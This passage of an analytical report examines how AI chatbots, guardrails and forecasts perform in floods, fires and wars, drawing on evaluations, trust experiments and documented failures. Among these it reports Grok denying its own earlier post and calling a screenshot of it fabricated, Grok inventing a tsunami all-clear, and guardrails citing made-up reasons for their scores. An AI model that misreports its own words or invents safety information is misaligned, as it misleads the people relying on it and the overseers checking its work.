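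Reporting can change as well. If journalists flee a region or a government closes its newspapers, a model that uses news articles may receive fewer reports of fighting even as it gets worse. Posts from the worst-hit part of a flood may stop because the phone masts have lost power. A model trained on complete records could underestimate the danger in both cases. Seeberger and colleagues' tests can't detect this error because they measure only how well a classifier sorts messages that people managed to send, in English, on one platform.

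The hardest thing to replay is how people respond to the forecast. Suppose a conflict model issues 100 warnings, each with a 30% chance of war, and the probabilities are correct. If governments respond to every warning and prevent half of the wars, 15 will break out instead of 30, and the model will appear to have overestimated the risk by a factor of two. Retraining it on those outcomes would make it underestimate the risk by half, and its next warning might be too weak for anyone to act on. A cyclone warning changes the number of deaths but not the storm, while a dam operator who releases water early because of a flood forecast can change the height of the river.

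## Experiments on language, wording and how people act on advice

Even with a good forecast and a working alert feed, the family has to read a message and decide what to do. They may get worse advice because they asked in Pashto, or they may understand a wrong answer and believe it. Researchers have run experiments on both problems.

### The same question in different languages

Taraaz's *Multilingual Humanitarian Response Eval (MHRE)* (2025) tests how chatbots answer refugees and asylum seekers. Taraaz, a nonprofit that studies technology and human rights, gave 120 prompts written by experts to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Small in English, Arabic, Farsi, Pashto and Sorani Kurdish. Native speakers compared the English answers with those in the other languages, which produced 655 annotated data points. They judged whether the advice was practical, accurate, safe, respectful and free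 of discrimination, and whether the model had refused to answer or withheld information.

*Lost in AI mistranslation*, written by Taraaz and Respond Crisis Translation, which supplied the evaluators, reports that every model gave better answers in English in every situation measured. The non-English answers had more language errors, were less specific and empathetic, and were harder to act on. The gaps were widest for Sorani and Pashto, and some Sorani answers were complete nonsense.

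Users can recognize nonsense, but they are less likely to notice when a fluent answer leaves out a warning that English speakers get. One prompt came from an undocumented person with chest pain, night sweats and weight loss who could not see a doctor. In English, Gemini sometimes refused to list herbal remedies, said that the symptoms were serious and advised professional care. In Pashto, Arabic and Kurdish, it never did so, and all the models listed remedies in every run.

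In another case, a Farsi answer advised a political refugee to contact the Iranian embassy. The Farsi may have been good, but the advice assumed that government offices are safe for everyone. The same assumption could be dangerous in a war. "Ask at the nearest checkpoint" is sensible advice in a flood, but it could get someone arrested if the other side holds the checkpoint.

The accuracy scores are the weakest part of this evidence. Taraaz notes that evaluators could search the web but did not always verify the organisations and laws that the models named. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, though the Anti-Defamation League still found a gap between languages in a March 2026 test. JNS's *AI chatbots struggle to identify Jew-hatred in Persian, ADL finds* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok did significantly worse in Persian than in English. The questions covered antisemitism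 and the 2026 Iran war, so the result doesn't show how well the chatbots would advise someone on where to shelter.

Translation errors can also change what other people do. Respond Crisis Translation's *AI Machine Translation Jeopardizing Afghan Asylum Claims* describes frequent errors in machine translations of Pashto and Dari, and attributes the rejection of at least one Afghan refugee's claim to them. The organisation says that officials reject applications because mistranslations make them look inconsistent. It provides human translators, so it has an interest in the subject, but the mechanism is plausible. The applicant may also be unable to read the English version and correct it.

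A flood warning has less text to mistranslate, but its readers have less time to get a second opinion. If a translation dropped the "not" from "do not use the river road", a family could be driving towards the water within minutes.

### Automatic checks in two languages

An agency that can't have a native speaker read every answer may rely on a guardrail instead. Many guardrails are themselves language models, so they may have the same weaknesses in other languages. Mozilla.ai, which makes open-source AI tools, tested three guardrails in *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*. The test used 30 questions that asylum seekers or the officials interviewing them might ask, each in English and Farsi. The three models from the Taraaz evaluation produced 180 answers.

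Each guardrail graded every answer against a safety policy written in English, then against the same policy in Farsi. One author, a fluent Farsi speaker who has worked on refugee issues, graded the answers by hand.

| Guardrail | Compared with the human grader | Effect of switching the policy's language |
|---|---|---|
| FlowJudge (scores 1 to 5) | 0.4 to 1.2 points more lenient on average | Score moved by 2 points or more in 0 to 2 of 60 cases per model |
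| Glider (scores 0 to 4) | 0.5 to 1.8 points stricter on average | Score moved by 2 points or more in 22 to 32 of 60 cases per model |
| AnyLLM with GPT-5-nano (pass or fail) | Failed 29 of 180 answers with the English policy and 20 with the Farsi one; the human failed 7 | Verdict changed in 6 to 13 of 60 cases per model |

Glider's score often changed by at least half the scale even though the answer and the meaning of the policy stayed the same. An agency that translated its policy for local staff could unintentionally change which answers reached users.

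FlowJudge's scores could mislead an agency about who was getting good service, even though they look far more consistent. With the English policy, FlowJudge gave GPT-4o's answers an average of 4.56 in Farsi and 4.16 in English, and Mistral Small's answers 4.65 in Farsi and 4.20 in English. The human grader rated the Farsi answers lower for both models.

Using the English policy, AnyLLM failed about four times as many answers as the human did. If a service escalated every failed answer, its moderators would get roughly four times as many cases. In the earlier queue example, an increase of less than a fifth quadrupled the delay.

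The guardrails sometimes gave made-up reasons for their scores. FlowJudge marked one answer as dangerous for discouraging medical help, but the answer had not discouraged it. A moderator who read that explanation before the answer could waste time looking for the problem or reject good advice.

None of the guardrails could look anything up. One question came from an Iranian in Milan who needed to know the deadline for appealing a rejected asylum claim. The models gave deadlines of around 15 and 30 days, and their Farsi and English answers were inconsistent. FlowJudge still described answers to this question as factual. Someone who is told 30 days when the limit is 15 could lose the right to appeal. A guardrail like this would have similar difficulty spotting an out-of-date answer about the river road. Mozilla.ai recommends giving guardrails search tools, though searches could also return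 outdated pages.

This was a small test with one human grader, whose average scores for the same answers differ by up to about 0.3 points between the two scales. Small differences in scores therefore mean little, but Glider's scores vary too much to be explained this way. FlowJudge and Glider were each run only once, so some of their variation could be chance.

The Taraaz evaluation also found problems with automatic grading. Respond Crisis Translation reports that human evaluators found gaps in tone and empathy in 241 cases, while a Gemini model acting as judge found them in 159. The model never chose "unsure" in 655 evaluations, and it sometimes credited answers with safety disclaimers they didn't contain.

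### Following a machine that has already failed

An experiment with a robot suggests that the family may accept a wrong answer that gets past the checks, even if the system has made mistakes before. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Robinette, Li and colleagues had volunteers follow a guide robot to a meeting room. For half of them, the robot went into the wrong room and circled before finding the right one. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The robot pointed to an unfamiliar exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway the volunteers had come in through.

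Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) reports that all 26 volunteers in its main experiment followed a robot in a simulated emergency. Only 13 of them had seen the robot go wrong beforehand, so the true rate for that group could be as low as about 75%, which is still very high. The team also ran smaller trials, with 42 volunteers in all. Some people followed the robot even after an experimenter told them that it had broken down. Volunteers questioned it only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself, and even then some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

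The volunteers may not have believed they were in danger. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations the researchers considered, including politeness and a belief that the experiment required them to follow the robot. These are good reasons not to apply the 100% figure to a real fire. But in earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people stopped trusting a robot that made mistakes. Experiments in which volunteers calmly answer questions at a screen could therefore understate how much people rely on a machine in an emergency.

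Unlike the robot, a chatbot can argue for its advice. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser before giving a final answer. Some people got a language model that always argued for the right answer, and others got one that always argued for the wrong answer.

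When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to rely on the accurate model 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the model that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that was always right. The researchers treat those two rates as no different. Trust started high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes, so people may trust a new service before they have evidence that it is reliable.

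A family in a flood may not find out whether the advice was right until they reach the water. The questions in the experiments were puzzles with nothing at stake, and the first experiment used psychology students, so the exact rates won't carry over to disasters. Feedback will probably still matter, because someone who can't check an answer has little else to judge the system by.

Jones and colleagues also found that conversations persuaded people much more than simply stating the model's answer. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion. People relied on models more than on human advisers (83% against 65%), but the human advisers were other participants, not experts. A plain notice that the police closed the river road at two o'clock might therefore be safer than a friendly conversation about the closure, though fewer people may act on the notice when it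 is right.

University of Pennsylvania researchers gave 485 people puzzles and an AI assistant, and limited half of them to 30 seconds a puzzle. Digital Today reports that people accepted wrong answers more readily under time pressure, and less readily when they received rewards and immediate feedback. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that accuracy fell to about 31% when the assistant gave bad advice, although people's confidence rose. Digital Today reports that people accepted wrong answers 73.2% of the time, while The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* gives 80%.

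AI advice can also make people less willing to admit that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) used a model chosen because it was usually wrong on the study's questions. The Next Web reports that people working without AI admitted ignorance 44% of the time and had an accuracy of 27%. With the model's advice, these figures fell to 3% and 9%. Paying for correct answers raised them only to 8% and 16%. People often ring the road line because they recognise that they don't know, so a chatbot that answers when it should abstain can also stop its user from seeking help elsewhere.

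Better explanations may not solve this. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right in 75% of trials. A richer interface raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 67.8% to 77.4%, but lowered the share of wrong advice that they rejected from 43.8% to 35.4%. They were simply following it more often. If *a* is the share of advice that is correct, the change in the share of good decisions is

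$$0.096a - 0.084(1-a).$$

If people's habits stay the same, the richer interface therefore helps when the AI is right more than about 47% of the time and does harm when it is right less often. A system that is above this break-even point in a quiet month could fall below it during a flood.

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) had more success with colour-coded highlighting, which helped people notice errors in an AI search tool's answers and make more accurate decisions. They see it as a way to communicate uncertainty. It may help less with outdated answers, since a model's confidence is often just as high for those as for current ones. Highlighting based on how long ago a road was last checked might work better than highlighting based on confidence.

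*The Decision to Verify* (2026) points out that too little trust is also dangerous. A family that ignores a correct instruction to leave can drown, as can one that follows a wrong instruction to stay.

### Tone, culture and hurricane advice

Designers can change how much people trust a chatbot without making its advice more accurate. An online experiment in early 2024 tested this with 441 Black, Hispanic and white residents of Florida. They imagined that forecasters expected a hurricane in the coming weeks, then spent an average of about seven minutes asking a GPT-4 chatbot how to prepare. The chatbot used a formal or informal tone. For some Black and Hispanic participants, it also adapted its language and advice to their community, for example by using a culturally familiar name.

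Participants rated the formal chatbot about one point less friendly on a seven-point scale. In the researchers' statistical model, formality directly raised credibility by 0.58 points, but each point of lost friendliness lowered it by 0.45, leaving a net gain of only about 0.13 points. People who found the chatbot credible said they were more likely to look for and share information, and felt better prepared.

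The researchers advise agencies to use a mainly formal tone, but their data give little reason to expect this to change behaviour. Neither the assigned tone nor the cultural tailoring had a correlation larger than 0.03 with any of the three outcomes. Formality's effects on sharing information were −0.18 through friendliness and +0.17 through credibility, which nearly cancel out. The links between credibility and preparedness come from comparing people's opinions with their other answers, so they don't show that a more credible chatbot would make anyone better prepared.

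The experiment also didn't measure whether the advice was right. The chatbot lacked local information such as nearby shelters, yet participants rated its credibility at 5.92 out of 7. "Preparedness" meant agreeing with statements such as feeling confident about protecting one's family, so someone with a wrong evacuation route could still score highly.

### Who acted on Climate RADAR's advice

Climate RADAR, the combined alert and language-model system described earlier, aims to get more people to take protective action. Lim reports that the share who did so rose from 41.9% to 79.4%, and that the time they took to act fell from 20.3 minutes to 11.7. These figures would be very impressive if they came from a real flood.

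It is hard to tell where these figures came from. Lim used replays of past events, a study with 52 people and a pilot with a city, but does not say how many people took part in the pilot. The main result is labelled "Pilot + controlled study" in a table that lists 52 participants. Elsewhere, Lim attributes an almost identical figure, 42%, to a "baseline simulation" of text-message alerts, but describes "participants" taking action in it.

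The percentages also don't fit 52 people. Whether the 52 are counted together or split into two groups, no whole numbers of people give both 41.9% and 79.4%. The figures may include pilot users or several trials per person. People probably did take part, but the result doesn't show how residents would behave in an actual emergency.

The baseline is also unclear. Lim describes it in one place as monitoring dashboards and in another as a text reading "Flood risk in your area". Comparing Climate RADAR with either would not show whether it is better than a well-written warning that names the road, the danger and the time to leave.

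The measure also counts whether people followed the system's recommendation, regardless of whether it was right. Climate RADAR would get the same score for sending 79% of families down a flooded road as for sending them to safety.

The results for different groups can still guide what to test next. In one comparison, 78% of all participants acted within 15 minutes, but only 63% of older people and 66% of recent migrants did. Simpler words, pictograms and step-by-step directions to a shelter raised those figures to 75% and 77%. Interviewees described the same obstacles: unfamiliar terms and trouble finding shelters. A clearer message can help only if the shelter is open.

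### False alarms and later warnings

Emergency managers often worry that people will ignore warnings after too many false ones, known as the "cry wolf" effect. Studies of this usually look at the false-alarm ratio:

$$\text{FAR} = \frac{\text{false warnings}}{\text{all warnings}}$$

The share of warnings that are false differs from the share of quiet days on which a system warns. Suppose 50 of 1,000 days are dangerous, and a system warns on all 50 and on half of the other 950. It issues 525 warnings, of which 475, or about 90%, are false. Without access to alerts, Fadurudeen's assistant raised "moderate" or higher concern on almost half of quiet days.

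Studies disagree on whether false alarms make people less likely to act on warnings. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor et al., 2015) found that people in US counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to take protective action after a tornado warning. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), a survey of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, found that a county's false-alarm ratio did not predict protective action, and concluded that fears of complacency may be overblown.

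In both studies, people's impressions of how often warnings were false were only weakly related to their county's actual ratio. This makes the result from Trainor and colleagues harder to explain, since people can't consciously discount warnings based on a number they don't know. They might copy neighbours who have stopped reacting, or counties with many false alarms might differ in some other way that affects behaviour. Surveys of this kind can't show whether either explanation is right, but they do suggest that an agency shouldn't hold back a well-founded warning just because the last one was false.

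People may not respond to chatbots as they do to tornado warnings, which come from a single well-known authority. The experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest that people lose trust in a system when they see its mistakes, but some mistakes are much easier to see than others. If a chatbot predicts a flood that doesn't come, everyone in the area soon knows, whereas a family that stays at home because of a false report of a road closure may never find out. People could therefore learn to doubt a chatbot's alarms while continuing to believe its false reports of closures.

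### From a wrong answer to a harmful act

A wrong answer about the road does harm only if the system sends it, the family follows it and nothing corrects them in time. The chance of this is

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{wrong}) \times P(\text{sent}) \times P(\text{followed}) \times P(\text{uncorrected})$$

where each probability after the first assumes that the earlier steps have happened. With illustrative values of 10%, 90%, 80% and 90%, the chance is about 6.5%. Halving any one of them halves the total, so an agency can start with whichever is easiest to reduce.

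If one answer in ten is wrong and about 65% of families act on it, 1,000 families asking about the same road will take an average of 65 harmful actions. The harm won't be spread evenly if they all get the same answer. There is a one in ten chance that the answer is wrong for everyone, in which case about 650 families act on it. A service should therefore take extra care with answers it is about to repeat to many people.

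Current alerts and recent road checks can prevent an error before the system sends an answer. A guardrail may catch advice that breaks a policy, and a reviewer who knows the user's language and circumstances can catch unsuitable advice to visit an embassy.

The wording of an answer can give the family a way to test it. Unlike "The road is open", the answer "The road was open at noon; turn back at the chapel if there is water on the bridge" tells them how old the information is and what to look for. Robinette and colleagues' volunteers questioned the robot only when they could see its mistake during the emergency, so a visible test like this might help. The family needs a safe place to turn round, and the test won't work in the dark or for dangers that people can't see, such as a mined road.

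A service can also correct an answer after sending it. Lim proposes retracting or correcting an alert within three minutes if the estimated risk falls below a set level. The alert would go to at most 20% of the people at risk in the first two minutes, which limits the damage from a wrong alert but delays a correct one for everyone else. An operator would have to approve citywide sirens and shelter openings.

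Most chatbots reply only when someone writes to them, so a service would need another way to send corrections. To tell people that a road they had asked about was now closed, it would have to keep a record of who asked and be able to contact them. In a war, anyone who obtained that record could learn which families planned to flee and by which road.

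## Reports of failures in actual disasters and wars

If a chatbot sent a family down a flooded road and they turned back in time, the mistake would probably go unreported. Failures usually become public because a journalist tested a system, a researcher collected its replies or a user posted a screenshot. The known failures have four probable causes: the system had no current data, presented old data as current, relied on false or disputed sources, or invented something. The cause of a particular failure is usually a guess, because outsiders can see the answer but rarely the documents the system used to write it.

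### No current data

Cal Fire, California's firefighting agency, added a chatbot called Ask CAL FIRE to its website in May 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom's office promised "near-real-time emergency information" in its announcement, *California launches new AI-powered chatbot that provides wildfire resources in 70 languages* (2025). When CalMatters tested the chatbot over the following weeks, it couldn't give any information about evacuation orders. When asked who issues them, it sometimes correctly answered law enforcement and sometimes said it didn't know.

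A chatbot replying that it doesn't have the answer is much safer than one giving a false all-clear, but someone who can smell smoke has still lost time. Issac Sanchez, the agency's deputy chief of communications, agreed that people could reasonably expect the chatbot to answer questions about evacuations. He said that if a fire had no evacuation orders, it should answer that there don't appear to be any.

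That answer is safe only if the software has just checked a complete list of orders. If it searches web pages that don't list the orders, it will find none for any fire, including one about to reach a town. Cal Fire would then have replaced a useless answer with a falsely reassuring one, the error that Fadurudeen measured in the storm assistant.

A chatbot can also deny that an event happened because it has no information about it. After a magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Russia's Pacific coast in July 2025, someone posted an exchange online in which a chatbot insisted that there was no such earthquake or tsunami warning and called the information a hoax. It told the user to trust only official alerts and major broadcasters. This was good advice, and following it would have exposed the mistake. The free version of Google's Gemini confirmed the earthquake when a user asked. The exchange is unverified,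 but a model with a training cutoff before the earthquake and no working search could easily produce it.

### Old data served as current

In mid-June 2025, CalMatters asked the Cal Fire chatbot whether the Ranch Fire, which covered 4,293 acres in San Bernardino County, was contained. The chatbot replied that the fire was 50% contained according to the "latest" update, from June 10. That update was six days old, and the fire was actually 85% contained.

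The answer included its date, so a careful reader could have spotted the problem, but someone who saw the word "latest" might not have looked for anything newer. The answer also erred on the cautious side, but the same delay would be more dangerous with a new fire. In October 2026, Cal Fire's *Incidents* page listed the Henderson Fire in San Diego County at 1,117 acres and 0% contained. That fire had started on October 15, so a chatbot running six days behind would have had no record of it until October 21.

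CalMatters reports that none of the chatbot's answers was incorrect, presumably because the 50% figure had been right on June 10. But the chatbot said that Cal Fire had no job openings when the state's job site listed two. The test result would have been worse if outdated answers had been counted as wrong.

The chatbot's answers also changed with the wording of the question. It listed supplies when the reporters asked, "What should I have in my evacuation kit?" When they asked about a "go bag", a "wildfire ready kit" or a "fire preparedness kit", it gave only a link to a preparedness site, sometimes with a message that it wasn't sure what to pack. That site uses two of those three terms.

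Sanchez said that he and a team of about four had tested the chatbot before launch with questions they expected the public to ask. Two outside experts told CalMatters that agencies should do more than this, and start earlier. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, said that before choosing a vendor, an agency should decide how well a chatbot must perform, ideally using benchmarks from an independent third party. He said it should also assess the benefits and risks before release. Mila Gascó-Hernandez, who studies government chatbots at the University at Albany, recommended having members of the public try the system, with questions representative of the people the agency serves. She said that people facing a fire won't stop to think about how to phrase a question.

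Better testing would have revealed that the containment figure was old, but Cal Fire would still have needed a source for newer ones. R Street Institute's *Cal Fire's 'innovation theater' creates a chatbot safety risk* argues that the agency needed automatic feeds from field crews and county emergency systems, which could have updated its ordinary website without any chatbot. The lack of such feeds does seem to have been the main fault. The think tank also blames Governor Newsom's 2023 order encouraging state agencies to use generative AI, though Cal Fire says the chatbot was unrelated to the order.

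It is unclear whether Cal Fire has fixed these problems. In early May the chatbot couldn't answer "What can you help me with?", but by mid-June it could. Sanchez said his team was reviewing users' questions to improve other answers. The Markup (2025) carried the CalMatters article that July, and no one has published a retest since.

Cal Fire now offers better data. Its incidents page includes a map layer for evacuation orders, and the Los Angeles Times article *Cal Fire has a new app* (2026) describes AwareCA, an app that takes evacuation updates and fire maps from official sources in near real time. Neither is evidence that the chatbot uses this information. Software that reads the text of web pages may not be able to read a map layer.

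Old data may have contributed to the deaths of more than 150 people when missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on February 28, 2026, the first day of the war between the United States, Israel and Iran. According to Military Times, sources briefed on preliminary findings told CNN that the US military had based its target coordinates on outdated intelligence that didn't show the school.

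The school strike in Iran shouldn't count as a known AI failure. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former military officials and people familiar with the bombing who say that humans were responsible. Critics had quickly blamed AI, and targeting software did generate hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours of the campaign. If the preliminary findings are right, an old database entry was enough to cause the deaths, whether a person or a program read it.

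### False and disputed sources

Grok is a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X. It replies publicly when a user tags it in a post. In June 2025, during the first days of the war between Israel and Iran, many people used it to check whether videos were real and claims were true.

*Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), by the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), examined those replies. DFRLab collected about 450,000 of Grok's posts in English, Arabic and Spanish from June 12 to 15, and used a GPT-4.1 model to pick out nearly 130,000 that related to the conflict. Almost half of those were about misinformation and verification, so people often used Grok to check claims during the war.

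The researchers then looked closely at a few cases, including the fake video of Tel Aviv's main airport in ruins. Users tagged Grok about it 353 times and got 312 replies. At first, 31% of the replies said the video showed damage at the Tel Aviv airport. Another 3% accepted the damage as real but placed it at a different airport. Some replies posted within the same minute contradicted each other.

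If each reply independently had a 31% chance of confirming the Tel Aviv damage, two people asking about the video would get conflicting answers about 43% of the time (2 × 0.31 × 0.69). People can discover this inconsistency only if they ask again or compare answers. Those checks may not reveal an error caused by an outdated page, which can give every family the same wrong answer about a road.

Grok's accuracy improved after X displayed a community note, a correction written by the site's users, under the video. Grok cited the note 67 times as evidence that the video was fake, though it still sometimes called the footage real. The improvement depended on people who had already checked the video, so it wouldn't have helped anyone who asked Grok before the note appeared.

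Grok could also make mistakes when it relied on accurate news. Another AI-generated video showed buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv after a supposed Iranian strike. Several of Grok's replies called the video real, based on live reports from CBS News, Newsweek and CNN. The reports were accurate, but they didn't show that the video was authentic. During a flood, a system with web search could similarly use a genuine report of flooding in the valley to confirm a fake photograph of the river road.

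Grok also gave conflicting replies about whether one account was the official account of Iran's military, so a user who asked it to check the account might have got either answer. In a war, an evacuation notice from a convincing impostor could send people towards danger.

Similar errors appeared in the 2026 war. Factnameh, in *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it*, compared Grok's answers with what its fact-checkers established about the images:

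| What users asked about | Grok's answer | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the school in Minab | A 2014 school attack in Peshawar, Pakistan | The strike of February 28, 2026 |
| Images of rows of new graves | Jakarta, with a different explanation in other replies | Graves in Minab for people killed at the school |
| Video of missiles falling like rain | In English, real strikes on Israel; in Arabic, footage linked to Gaza | An AI-generated video |
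| Video presented as strikes on Israel | Recent footage from Tehran | An earlier Israeli strike in Gaza |

Factnameh doesn't say how many answers it reviewed, so these may be the worst of thousands. But they show that the same system could call a fake real and assign a real attack to another country. According to Factnameh, people took the wrong answers as confirmation and spread them, but it doesn't report that anyone was hurt because they believed one.

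The Irish broadcaster RTÉ describes another Grok answer about the Minab footage, this one placing it in Kabul in 2021. Some X users were claiming that the strike never happened and that the footage was propaganda. RTÉ treats the answer as an example of misinformation on X shaping Grok's answers.

Grok's training may also have contributed. A model trained before February 2026 could have learned a lot about the attacks in Peshawar and Kabul, but nothing about the one in Minab. Grok may therefore have matched a damaged school to attacks covered in its training data. This would also fit DW's finding that Grok attributed 2025 photographs of malnourished children in Gaza to other crises. Testing this explanation would require knowing what Grok retrieved for each answer, which the public replies don't show.

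Alex Mahadevan, who directs a media-literacy project at the Poynter Institute, told Factnameh that the wording of a question can influence how Grok interprets an image. He recommends asking it to describe only what is visible or to read out any text, instead of asking "Is this real?" Even this isn't fully reliable, because Grok read "Gaza" and "Beirut Airport" in the fake airport video, where the only text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic.

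During the Texas floods of July 2025, people also asked chatbots who was to blame. On July 5, while searches were still underway, Grok linked the deaths to the Trump administration's cuts to the weather service and its parent agency, claiming that the cuts had impaired forecasts and that warnings had underestimated the rain. After users complained, Grok said there was no evidence yet directly tying the cuts to the deaths. It also denied having written the first post and called a screenshot of it a fabrication.

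ChatGPT answered "no" to a yes-or-no question about the same claim, citing PolitiFact and the Associated Press. The underlying question was still in dispute, so a confident answer either way was premature. Grok's denial of its own post was false. These answers could affect whom people blame or whether they trust the next forecast, but they contained no advice about where to go, and there is no record that they harmed anyone.

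### Invention

The earthquake off Russia also led to the clearest known case of a chatbot giving a false all-clear in a real emergency. The Star's *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information* (2025) reports that Grok repeatedly told X users that Hawaii's tsunami warning had been cancelled. In one post, it claimed the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center had cancelled the warning at 3:23 p.m. because data showed no significant waves, and added, "Hawaii is safe."

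In fact, the center had issued the warning at 2:43 p.m. and kept it in force until after 10:30 p.m., when it downgraded it to an advisory. The waves didn't reach the islands until the evening, so a calm sea at 3:23 would not have meant the islands were safe. Four minutes after the false claim, Grok correctly told another user that evacuations were under way.

Grok had access to the correct answer within minutes, so a lack of information alone doesn't explain the error. It also cited sources incorrectly for the cancellation. It may have made up the cancellation or misapplied a report about somewhere else, and nobody outside the company can tell which. Either error would mislead a person on the beach in the same way, and the precise time and named authority make the claim more convincing.

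People also complained about Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. One critic had added "+ai" to a search to make a summary appear, so it is unclear how many ordinary users saw the same text. Google replied that its search updates quickly with new information and that it was now showing a dedicated alert for the topic. X didn't reply to the reporter. Grok responded to a complaint with "We'll improve accuracy", but the chatbot's reply doesn't commit the company to anything.

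X users found the errors by comparing Grok's posts with official information, and the danger passed without major damage. The Star doesn't describe anyone who stayed near the shore because of Grok, so harm is possible but undocumented. If the waves had been larger, a correction might have come too late. Beaty (2025), in *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here's how to fix that*, notes that engagement with a viral post can fall by half in under two hours, often before fact-checkers respond. Beaty suggests that platforms notify accounts that have already seen a false post. X could do this more easily than most chatbot services because people tagged Grok publicly.

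Officials sometimes pass invented information on to the public. The Alabama emergency manager's inaccurate graphic of hurricane winds, described earlier, came to light in October 2026 when a meteorologist told Laura Myers, an emergency-management expert at the University of Alabama, about it. Myers told Bittle that the manager wanted people to focus on the risk in his county, and that the chatbot gave him what he wanted.

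A resident who saw the graphic would have had little reason to doubt it, because it came from the official responsible for warning them. Bittle reports the story third-hand, though, and doesn't name the county or the chatbot. Bittle also doesn't report how far the winds on the map were from the real forecast, whether the manager withdrew the map, or whether anyone acted on it. Bittle explains that such tools are appealing because emergency managers often write in jargon and leave out things the public needs to know. Using AI to reword a weather service forecast seems much less risky than asking it to map the hazard, because a manager can compare the new wording with the original.

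The error with the greatest potential for harm occurred in the US military. In September 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) revealed that a report circulated that spring, during the war with Iran, had wrongly claimed that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* gives more of their account, which relied on four people familiar with the episode. An analyst had given a chatbot classified intercepts and public information, including details from the ship's manifest, and the chatbot misidentified the cargo.

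The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into an intelligence report and sent it out. By the time officials looked more closely at the evidence, troops were preparing to board the ship and military aircraft were in the air. The second use of AI may have mattered as much as the first, because it put a chatbot's guess into the standard format of an intelligence report, where readers couldn't easily distinguish it from an analyst's judgement.

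One source called the report "entirely false", but The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* notes that CNN couldn't identify the ship's actual cargo or establish whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The Pentagon didn't respond to CNN's questions. The chatbot probably invented the information, but it could have misread a real document or combined two true facts wrongly.

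The officials stopped the operation, so the only documented harm was a false alarm and the resources it used. Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China* reports that the US government has no single set of standards for verifying information from AI tools. A source told CNN that similar fabrications had turned up elsewhere in the intelligence agencies. Some intelligence officials said AI was increasing the pressure on analysts to produce reports faster, which leaves less time for the kind of check that caught this error.

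### Why known failures can't be turned into a failure rate

Calculating a failure rate requires the total number of questions, but NPR (2025) reports that neither social media companies nor chatbot makers have shared how often people ask chatbots about current events. The 31% in DFRLab's study is the share of replies that got one fake video wrong before a correction appeared. It doesn't measure how often Grok was wrong about the war as a whole, or about shelters or roads.

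The known cases are also a poor guide to which chatbot is least reliable. Grok appears in many of them partly because it answers in public, where researchers can collect hundreds of thousands of its replies. Suppose one chatbot answers a million questions in public and gets 1% wrong, and people report one in 100 of its mistakes. Another answers ten million questions in private and gets 2% wrong, but people report only one in 100,000 of its mistakes. The first will have 100 known failures and the second will have two, even though the second gave 20 times as many wrong answers.

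Audits can count answers properly, but their headline figures can combine different kinds of failure. NewsGuard, which tests 11 AI tools every month, found that 40% of their responses in June 2025 either contained false information or failed to answer. These two failures could have very different consequences for someone deciding whether to evacuate.

Correct answers also get much less attention, although some of these investigations recorded them. The Cal Fire chatbot correctly listed active fires. Grok rejected a conspiracy theory that cloud seeding had caused the Texas floods. When a post claimed that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent and was safe in Israel, DFRLab checked more than 170 of Grok's replies and found that Grok consistently said it couldn't verify the claim. The post had over four million views, so these replies may have done some good.

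People make the same kinds of mistakes. During a 2026 fire in Orange County, California, a regional captain for Watch Duty, a wildfire app that relies on staff and volunteers, reported too early that officials had lifted an evacuation order. This was a false all-clear, like Grok's in Hawaii, but Watch Duty quickly corrected it. The Los Angeles Times also reports that Los Angeles County sent mistaken evacuation alerts during the 2025 fires. To compare the reliability of chatbots and these services, researchers would need to ask both the same questions during the same fire and keep every answer.

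## Field trials and surveys in humanitarian services

An aid agency that runs a chatbot can see what people actually ask and have its staff judge the replies, while a journalist who tests one sees only the answers to their own questions. Signpost, the International Rescue Committee's information service, had staff score a chatbot's answers for six months in four countries. The organisation has been open about how often the chatbot failed, but it was grading its own system, and its published criteria don't cover whether the facts were current.

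### How Signpost built and supervised its chatbot

In July 2023, Signpost's local teams were asking whether they could build a ChatGPT bot that replied directly to clients (the service's users), and Signpost said no. Signpost expected that even a well-prepared bot would give some good answers and many incomplete or wrong ones, and it counted both incomplete and wrong answers as misinformation. Moderators, the staff who answer clients' messages, had to verify any AI-written text before a client saw it. Signpost also warned that ChatGPT's information dated from before September 2021.

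The guidance did not rule out a bot answering directly in future. Such a bot would have to learn from Signpost's own information, pass rigorous tests outside the live service, keep to approved content and identify itself as a bot. These conditions guard against made-up answers, but a bot that met them all could still repeat an approved article that was out of date.

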